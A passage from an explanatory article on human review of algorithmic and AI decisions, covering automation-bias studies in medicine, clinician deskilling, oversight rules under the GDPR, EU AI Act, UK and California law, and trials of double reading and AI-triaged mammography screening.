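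*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a research review, concluded that people think more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to justify themselves to a certain kind of audience. The audience must be well informed and care about how they reached a decision, and they must not know its views. The students in the cockpit had to explain whether they had been accurate. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. A naviHealth case manager knew which answer would please her supervisor before she opened the file.

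### The case for limiting overrides

An organisation may have good reasons to make overriding difficult, since reviewers can be less accurate than the system and are usually less consistent. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies in medicine and psychology, found that formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Experts often did as well, but did substantially better in only a small minority of the studies.

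Inconsistency alone can make an expert less accurate. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) fitted a formula to the judgements of each of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality test. The formulas were generally more accurate than the psychologists, because they weighted the scores the same way in every case, while a person's weighting varies. The improvement was modest, but it required no new information about the patients.

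Overrides in real workplaces can also make results worse. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. New employees stayed about 15 per cent longer after the companies began testing. Managers could still hire applicants with lower scores over those with higher ones, and the managers who made more of these exceptions hired employees who left sooner. If the managers had been using valuable information from interviews, the employees they hired as exceptions should have stayed longer.

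Results varied more among judges deciding on bail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and that the other 10 per cent did better. Most overrides by the lower-performing judges were estimated to be no better than random. A ban on overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges.

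These results make requiring a second opinion more attractive than either banning overrides or allowing them freely. Beebe's hospital may have had this in mind. Even if a nurse is 95 per cent sure that an alert is wrong, a blood test may be worth doing for a 5 per cent chance of catching a deadly illness early, and a doctor may know something about the patient that the nurse doesn't.

Requiring a second person to approve overrides helps less if reviewers stop raising their doubts. Suppose nurses would override 100 alerts if they could do so alone, and 60 of those overrides would be right. They would correct 60 errors and introduce 40, a net gain of 20. Suppose instead that they must ask a doctor, who approves 90 per cent of the right overrides and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. If the nurses ask every time, they correct 54 errors and introduce 12, a net gain of 42. But if they raise only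 half of their doubts because asking feels risky, they correct 27 errors and introduce 6, a net gain of 21, which is about the same as without the doctor.

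## Are confident and experienced reviewers less easily misled?

A nurse with the authority to override an alert still has to trust her own judgment over the software's. Experienced reviewers tend to be better at this than beginners, but they also accept many wrong outputs, and confident reviewers aren't always accurate.

"Confidence" can mean three things here. The nurse may be confident in her own ability to recognise sepsis. She may be more or less certain that this particular patient has it. She may also trust the system, expecting its output to be right. In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues found that experts with more experience and more confidence when working alone relied less on the AI, while those who were more confident when working with the AI relied on it more.

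Trusting a system is also different from relying on it. Lee and See's research review *Trust in automation* treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. A nurse who distrusts an alert may still follow it for fear of blame.

### When trust exceeds self-confidence

In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray studied when people hand control to a machine. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it on automatic. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the 1992 experiment, in which people completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. A pump failed on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each failure.

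Lee and Moray proposed that people compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in doing the job themselves. People tend to hand over control when their trust is higher and take it back when their self-confidence is higher. An operator may therefore use an automatic controller she hardly trusts if she thinks she would do even worse.

Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), tested this by measuring both trust and self-confidence. A statistical model based on the two ratings and each person's general leaning towards automatic or manual control explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. The fit is close, but some of it comes from the personal leanings. Experiments of this kind also call for caution. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies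 of trust and human intervention* records a failed 2021 attempt to replicate a related pasteurisation study by Muir and Moray, though that attempt did not test Lee and Moray's explanation.

Lee also found that operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it. Lee and See point out that people may monitor a highly trusted system less, so they can miss its occasional failures and come to trust it even more.

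### Wrong advice to beginners and experts

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows the results, along with each group's average experience as reported in Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

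| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience improved accuracy a lot when the AI was wrong but only a little when it was right. But even the very experienced group chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Across all 40 mammograms, these figures average to 62 per cent correct for the inexperienced group and 71 per cent for the very experienced group. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent.

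The inexperienced radiologists' ratings fit Lee and Moray's explanation well. According to Diagnostic Imaging, their median rating was nine out of ten for the AI's accuracy and two out of ten for their own skill. The AI's ten correct suggestions during training had given them little reason to doubt it.

The radiologists never read the mammograms without AI, so some of their mistakes may have had nothing to do with the suggestions. A pilot study by Yan Chen and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, did compare readings with and without AI. Ten people read 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. Among the cancers the AI missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71 per cent alone to 39 per cent with the AI. The AI's false alarms did not have a similar effect, as readers correctly cleared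 39 per cent of the wrongly flagged cases with the AI, up from 21 per cent alone.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases with written advice, which was wrong in two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the doctors were told it came from an AI.

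Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but its supposed source did not significantly affect how accurate their diagnoses were. How much reviewers say they trust a system may therefore be a poor guide to how closely they follow it.

Among the radiologists, 28 per cent gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice, and another 28 per cent resisted the advice both times. Among the other doctors, the figures were 42 and 17 per cent. Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who were wrong both times "susceptible", but two cases are too few to show that a particular doctor is. If every radiologist had the same 50 per cent chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, a quarter would be wrong both times and a quarter would resist both times. The difference between the two specialties is better evidence, because it comes from more than 100 doctors in each.

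Radiologists with more years of experience were more accurate overall. But neither experience nor any other measured characteristic significantly predicted which doctors would follow wrong advice.

Training in how to use AI may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate an AI's answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

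Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, compared with 73.3 per cent for those whose recommendations included errors. The 73.3 per cent average includes the three cases with correct advice. If those doctors did as well on these three as the other group did overall, they scored about 62 per cent on the cases with errors. All the doctors in the trial worked with AI, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better without it.

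### Reviewers who overestimate themselves

High self-confidence can protect a reviewer from bad advice but can also lead her to reject good advice. Lee and See describe an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system, even though the system copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well.

In an experiment reported in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered logic questions with AI advice. Those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little, which lowered their results.

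Doctors may make the same mistake with language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those with only the usual sources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access to the model may have gained so little because they were too sure of their own diagnoses. But the researchers had written a careful prompt for the model working alone, and the doctors may not have known how to get equally good answers.

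### When agreement adds certainty but no evidence

Reviewers often feel more certain when the system's result matches their own. *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* reports interviews with medical staff in Manila who used software to check chest X-rays for tuberculosis. They said they felt more confident when the software's result matched theirs, especially in difficult cases, and examined the X-ray more thoroughly when it didn't.

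A reviewer has reason to be more confident when a system agrees with her if she reached her own view independently. Suppose a radiologist and a system are each right in 80 per cent of yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right in 64 per cent of cases and both wrong in 4 per cent, so when they agree, they are right 64 times in 68, or about 94 per cent of the time.

If she sees the output first and adopts it in half of the cases without forming her own view, she and the system agree in 84 per cent of cases instead of 68, but the answer they agree on is right only 86 per cent of the time. If she always adopts the output, they always agree and are right 80 per cent of the time, the same as the system alone.

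These kinds of agreement can feel the same to her, because each time she has looked at the X-ray and it seems to confirm what the software found. If she treats every agreement as independent, she will be too certain in the cases where she has contributed least. She will also look more closely only when she disagrees with the software, and so miss the mistakes she has adopted from it.

### Losing the skill to disagree

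Reviewers may become worse at a task if software does much of it for them. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in factories. Designers automate the normal running of a plant but expect a human operator to take over when conditions become abnormal, so the operator has to handle the hardest situations with little recent practice.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. As part of a trial, the AI was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost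 28 years' experience.

Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 colonoscopies. The difference is six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but a difference remained after adjusting for age and sex.

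The study was observational, so something else that changed between the two periods could explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points to workload. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with it. The second figure leaves out the first 100 at each centre after the introduction, so the increase may have been larger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also lists seasonal changes and differences between the patients as possible explanations.

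Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor who is used to seeing growths marked on the screen may search less carefully without the marks, but could still find as many as before if she made the effort. The drop also seems to have been mainly in less serious growths, since the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

A newer trial in Norway did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

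| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The inexperienced doctors had apparently neither lost skill nor learned much from the AI.

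The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss among experienced doctors. The confidence interval for that group includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The trials also used different AI products and measured slightly different things.

If skill does decline, years of experience will become a poorer guide to who can catch the system's mistakes. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment had read mammograms for an average of almost 11 years. A radiologist who spends as long reading them with AI help may not become as good at resisting wrong suggestions, though nobody has yet followed such a group long enough to find out.

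### Should reviewers be more confident?

Raising reviewers' self-confidence would make them reject more of the system's outputs, including correct ones. Suppose a reviewer is right in 90 of 100 familiar cases and 50 of 100 unfamiliar ones, while the system is right in 80 of each. If training makes her so confident that she always keeps her own answer, she gets 140 of the 200 cases right. If she always defers to the system, she gets 160. If she keeps her own answer in familiar cases and defers in unfamiliar ones, she gets 170. She needs confidence that matches her accuracy in each kind of case.

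Feedback is the obvious way to achieve this. In the logic experiment by He and colleagues, a tutorial helped people judge their own performance more accurately, and those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately. But the tutorial may have made reliance worse among people who had underestimated themselves. An organisation that gives everyone the same warning about overconfidence could therefore worsen reliance among reviewers who already defer too much.

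Feedback on single cases can also distort trust. Yang and colleagues gave 75 people a memory test with an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. After each question, participants learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong. The aid's mistakes changed trust more than its successes did.

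A reviewer who hears only about individual cases may therefore lose too much trust after one memorable failure. Showing her results from many cases at once, with her accuracy next to the system's for each kind of case, would probably help more. Her accuracy should be measured on judgements she made before seeing the system's output, because otherwise the figure would partly reflect the system's accuracy.

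## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

Employers mostly decide how long reviewers have for each case, what they can see and what happens to them if they disagree with the system. Some laws limit those choices. They usually require reviewers to have authority over the decision, and several also require them to look at the evidence, but none of the main European or American rules sets a minimum time per case.

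The rules also differ on the consequences of a token review. Under some, the organisation has breached a duty to provide proper oversight, while others treat its decisions as fully automated, which can make them illegal or give people extra rights.

### The EU's rule on solely automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right works as a ban, which applies whether or not anyone objects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new wording of the article that keeps the word "solely".

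Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer. European data protection regulators expected some organisations to add one in name only, so their guidance requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's results without any actual influence on them, the decisions still count as solely automated. The guidance isn't binding on courts, and it doesn't explain how to measure influence.

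Article 22 also provides for human review after the decision. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, cites European guidance that this review should include a "thorough assessment of all the relevant data", including anything the person adds. The ICO treats this standard as similar to the one for a reviewer who acts before the decision.

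### When the score is already the decision

Sometimes one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret. It said its clients made the decisions.

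The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) disagreed that this settled the matter. In *Case C-634/21* (2023), it ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the woman might never get an explanation. SCHUFA would not have to give one, because it would have made no decision, and the bank could not, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

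The ruling did not ban credit scores. It left a court in Wiesbaden to check whether German law provided a valid exception to Article 22.

The CJEU did not examine what the bank's staff did with the scores either. It relied on the German court's description that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Like any acceptance rate, that doesn't show how carefully staff checked the scores. The CJEU also didn't say how much reliance is "strong", or whether careful review by the bank would have changed the outcome.

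The ruling's scope is also unclear. The court was worried about a gap that arises when one organisation calculates the score and another uses it. An insurer that runs its own software can't send a customer elsewhere for an explanation, so the main question in its case is still whether its reviewer has a meaningful role.

### Competence, training and authority in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. It gives separate duties to providers, who develop or sell a system, and deployers, who use it.

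Adding a reviewer does not release an organisation from these duties. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". A company therefore can't avoid the Act by having someone click "approve", as it might hope to avoid Article 22. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the duties themselves.

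The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the design must enable reviewers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and "disregard, override or reverse" that output in any particular situation. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names.

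The evidence so far suggests that awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias. The students in Skitka's simulator knew that their automated aid could be wrong, and the doctors in Pakistan had practised evaluating AI answers critically, yet many in both groups seem to have followed bad advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it. The analysis also discusses how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. An inspector can check that a manual contains a warning, but can't easily check whether a reviewer still remembers it after hundreds of cases.

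Deployers control most of that context. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. Time could count as "necessary support", but the Act doesn't mention it.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. The rule doesn't require them to judge the images before seeing the system's result, so the same wrong match could mislead both.

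None of these oversight duties applies yet. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives employment, education and migration as examples. The date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028, which would usually cover sepsis software that counts as a medical device.

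The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but many existing systems may be exempt from them for longer. A system in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

### The UK's move from a ban to a right of challenge

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and has now rewritten its Article 22. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This puts the idea behind the European guidance into law, but the Act doesn't list what makes involvement meaningful. It requires people to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning an automated assessment of someone's characteristics or behaviour, and lets ministers add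 detail later.

The Act changes the rules for solely automated decisions more than it changes the definition of one. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* explains that the old ban will remain only for significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records or religious beliefs. Organisations can fully automate other significant decisions if they provide safeguards, including telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO describing this as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

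A British company therefore has less reason to employ reviewers just for show. But for many people, a human will review their case only if they ask.

The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO's guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is a consultation draft from 31 March, and the regulator says it will withdraw the old version when it finishes the new one. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations have been inconsistent in providing meaningful human involvement.

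### California's test and American health insurers

California defines human review in more detail. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if the business's reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

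A business that fails this test must tell people about the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. An earlier draft also covered software whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision. That draft was closer to the SCHUFA ruling because it included systems that strongly influence a reviewer who does examine the case.

American rules on health insurance focus on who may refuse to cover treatment. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another competent health professional must make that decision after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law doesn't protect everyone in the state, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that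 employers fund themselves.

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage plans, which naviHealth served, similarly require a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise to review a denial for lack of medical necessity before the plan issues it. The plan must consider the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. These standards have applied since January 2024. Federal guidance issued that February allows plans to use algorithms to help with decisions as long as they consider each patient's circumstances.

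Requiring a doctor to decide achieves little on its own, since doctors signed Cigna's batches of denials. The requirement to consider the patient's history matters more, because a reviewer has to open the record to do that. Arizona has gone further by requiring insurers' medical directors, since July 2026, to review each medical-necessity denial individually and use their own medical judgement.

### Ten seconds per case and no file

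The table compares what these rules require a reviewer to consider and what power they require her to have.

| Rule | Information | Authority | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, with regulators' guidance | All the relevant data | To change the decision | Applies |
| EU AI Act | Enough to interpret the output correctly | To override any output | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
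| UK data law | Not specified in the Act | Not specified in the Act | Applies, with new guidance in draft |
| California privacy rules | The output and other relevant information | To change the decision | Existing users must comply by January 2027 |
| California health-insurance law | Patient's history, circumstances and clinician's recommendation | To decide medical necessity | Applies |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Medical history, recommendations and clinical notes | To review a denial before the plan issues it | Applies |

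Suppose a benefits officer in an EU country reviews a system's recommendations to refuse housing benefit. She has ten seconds per case and can't open the claimant's file. Her job description gives her the right to override any recommendation.

She would probably fail the GDPR test. She has formal authority to change a result, but she can't consider all the relevant data and has almost no basis for doing so. Refusing housing benefit has a legal effect, so Article 22 applies if the decision is solely automated. Her agency would then need one of the three exceptions, most likely a national law that authorises automated decisions and protects claimants. Without an exception, its refusals would be unlawful even though an officer had approved them all.

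The outcome under the AI Act is less certain. Once it applies, the provider could point to an override button and a manual that explains the system's limits and warns of automation bias. The agency could show that the officer is trained and has authority to override. A regulator might reply that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in ten seconds, or that "necessary support" includes access to the file. Both readings are reasonable, but no court has confirmed them yet.

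The provider's instructions could settle the question. If they require a reviewer to read the file, the agency has to arrange it. But a provider that wants to sell its software as a way to save staff time has little reason to require a slow review.

Giving the officer the file but no more time would hardly help. At 240 words a minute, she could read 40 words in ten seconds, but a 2,000-word file would take her more than eight minutes. The duty to consider all the relevant data therefore requires allowing enough time to read it, although the GDPR guidance doesn't specify how much.

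It is harder to establish with either test whether a reviewer feels able to disagree. If the officer had the file and ten minutes but her manager reprimanded her for every override, the agency would still look compliant in its records. To discover this, a regulator would have to interview staff or examine how managers assess them, as the plaintiffs in the naviHealth lawsuit are trying to do.

### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

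Ben Green, who ran the loan and bail experiments with Chen, thinks there is a more basic problem than vague wording. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people can't provide the oversight they require. Reviewers generally fail to tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice, and explanations and warnings don't reliably fix this.

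Green argues that such policies can therefore do harm. A government that would hesitate to let a flawed algorithm decide alone may adopt it because a person has the final say. If the algorithm then makes a mistake, the agency that uses it and the company that sold it can blame that person.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, although the company kept its formula secret. The court said the score must not determine the sentence and required written warnings about its limits. But it did not require anyone to show that judges who read the warnings could tell which scores to discount.

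Green's claim about people's abilities is too broad if it means that review never works. Allegheny County's hotline workers corrected many scores that were too low, and experiments have found that people and AI together can outperform either alone when the people are better judges than the AI. But his claim about false reassurance doesn't depend on review always failing, because an agency can reassure the public by pointing to a reviewer whose performance it has never measured, even if she happens to be good at the job.

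One reply is that the law can demand proof that review works, and Green's own proposal includes such a requirement. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes his proposal as a move from human oversight to "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its reviewers could do what it expected of them. The public could then examine that case, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval.

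Existing law offers some support for demanding proof. In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU noted that organisations must be able to demonstrate that they comply with the GDPR's basic principles. A regulator could therefore ask the benefits agency for evidence that its officers change wrong recommendations more often than right ones, and refuse to accept a job description instead. The AI Act requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs could help provide such evidence, but Articles 14 and 26 don't require deployers to measure how well their reviewers perform.

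An agency that tests its own reviewers may choose easy cases, and good results wouldn't show that the automated system was worth using. For example, Poland's job centres could have trained their clerks to catch more wrong profiles, but the profiles would still have been based on unreliable data.

Under Green's proposal, an agency that can't provide the proof can't use human review to justify adopting the algorithm. Under a law like the UK's new one, the agency could often remove the reviewer and wait for people to complain about the automated decisions. Some of those people would lose their only chance to be heard before the decision took effect.

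## Which changes make review substantive?

An organisation that keeps human review can change how reviewers work, which cases they see and how managers judge them. Researchers have tested few of these changes on people doing their ordinary jobs. For each change, the table shows the strongest evidence and the main drawback.

| Remedy | Strongest evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers per case | Routine use in breast screening | Twice the reviewing time |
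| More review for selected cases | Randomised trial in breast screening | Less attention to the system's confident mistakes |
| Judging before seeing the output | Use in breast screening, without a test of the opposite order | Reviewers ignore some good advice |
| Seeded errors with feedback | Routine use at airports, with laboratory evidence of a benefit | Realistic test cases are hard to make |
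| Forced waiting or minimum times | Laboratory experiments | Staff time and irritation |
| Auditing agreements as well as overrides | Recommendations | Skilled auditors' time |
| Asking reasons for both | Recommendations | Time spent writing |
| Protecting staff who override | Recommendations | Possibly more mistaken overrides |
| Stopping the system when errors rise | Recommendations | Delays and false alarms |

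### One radiologist or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,270 second readings.

A second reviewer catches the most additional errors when she works independently of the first. If two reviewers each catch 70 per cent of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 91 per cent. If the second adopts the first one's answer in half of the cases, they catch only about 80 per cent. In Germany's screening programme the two radiologists read independently, but in the Swedish region that Lång and colleagues studied, the second normally sees the first one's assessment.

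The Swedish trial, MASAI, used AI to select which scans got a second reader. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading without AI. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. In earlier studies, the top tenth had contained 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers found at screening, so the trial kept a second reader for the scans likely to include most of the cancers.

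*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. AI-supported screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for double reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer. Cancers discovered between screenings, after a clear result, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. This difference could be due to chance, but AI-supported screening is unlikely to have increased the rate of these cancers by 20 per cent, the most the researchers were prepared to accept.

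Radiologists also did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group. In an interim analysis of 80,020 women, Lång and colleagues counted 46,345 readings in that group and 83,231 in the other.

MASAI is the best field evidence that an organisation can reduce review without making results worse, but it doesn't show which part of the arrangement helped. Radiologists in the AI group knew each scan's risk score before reading it and, on scans scoring 8 or more, saw marks on suspicious areas after a first reading without them. The trial also had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added to the software. All the readings took place at one unit, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging.

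### An alert after the first answer

The German PRAIM study provides field evidence on having reviewers judge a case before they see the software's assessment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as "normal" in the radiologist's list before she opened them. For the most suspicious scans, it showed nothing until she had given her answer. If she called such a scan unsuspicious, an alert showed her the area in question and prompted her to reconsider.

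The German radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their answer after 1,077, or 48 per cent. The veterinary radiologists who judged first almost never changed theirs. The German alert appeared rarely, pointed to one possible cancer and required a response, whereas the veterinary radiologists had to look through the AI's output for disagreements. Any of these differences might explain why the German radiologists changed their answers more often.

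The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38 per cent of the women recalled this way had cancer, compared with 14.5 per cent of all recalled women in the AI group. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, because a missed cancer may take years to appear.

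After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled similar numbers. But they chose when to use the AI software, and some used it to read the scans it had tagged "normal", then read the rest in their old software, where the alert could not appear. They did this partly because the new software at first couldn't enlarge all four images together, and partly because colleagues could more easily compare notes on a suspicious scan if they had all used the same program. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for the software's maker, Vara, changed their analysis to correct for this. A hospital that installs a similar alert would need to check whether its staff use it on the difficult cases.

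### Three people for the work of seven

In MASAI, every scan still had at least one human reader. An organisation with fewer staff may have to choose between reviewing everything quickly and leaving some cases unreviewed.

Suppose a benefits agency's system processes 10,000 cases a month and a proper review takes six minutes. Reviewing them all takes 1,000 hours, or about seven people working 140 hours each. The agency has three reviewers, who have 420 hours between them. They can spend two and a half minutes on every case or review 4,200 cases properly.

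Suppose also that 500 outputs are wrong, and that a reviewer catches 70 per cent of errors in six minutes but only 40 per cent in two and a half.

| Arrangement | Wrong outputs caught |
|---|---|
| Seven people, every case for six minutes | 350 |
| Three people, every case for two and a half minutes | 200 |
| Three people, 4,200 random cases for six minutes | 147 |
| Three people, 4,200 selected cases containing 80 per cent of the errors | 280 |

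If the agency can't predict where the errors are, a quick look at every case catches more of them than a review of selected cases. Selection is better if the 4,200 chosen cases contain more than 57 per cent of the errors, because catching 70 per cent of those would exceed the 40 per cent caught by a quick look at everything. Choosing the cases where the system is least confident can sometimes achieve this, as it did for the beer and book reviews in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. But if a system makes its worst mistakes confidently, this method would leave many of them unreviewed.

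The answer also depends on what a reviewer can do in two and a half minutes. If the decisive letter is deep in the file and quick reviews catch only 20 per cent of errors, they correct 100, fewer than proper reviews of randomly chosen cases would. Hurried reviewers may also override correct outputs. If they do so in 2 per cent of the 9,500 correct cases, they introduce 190 errors, almost as many as the 200 they correct.

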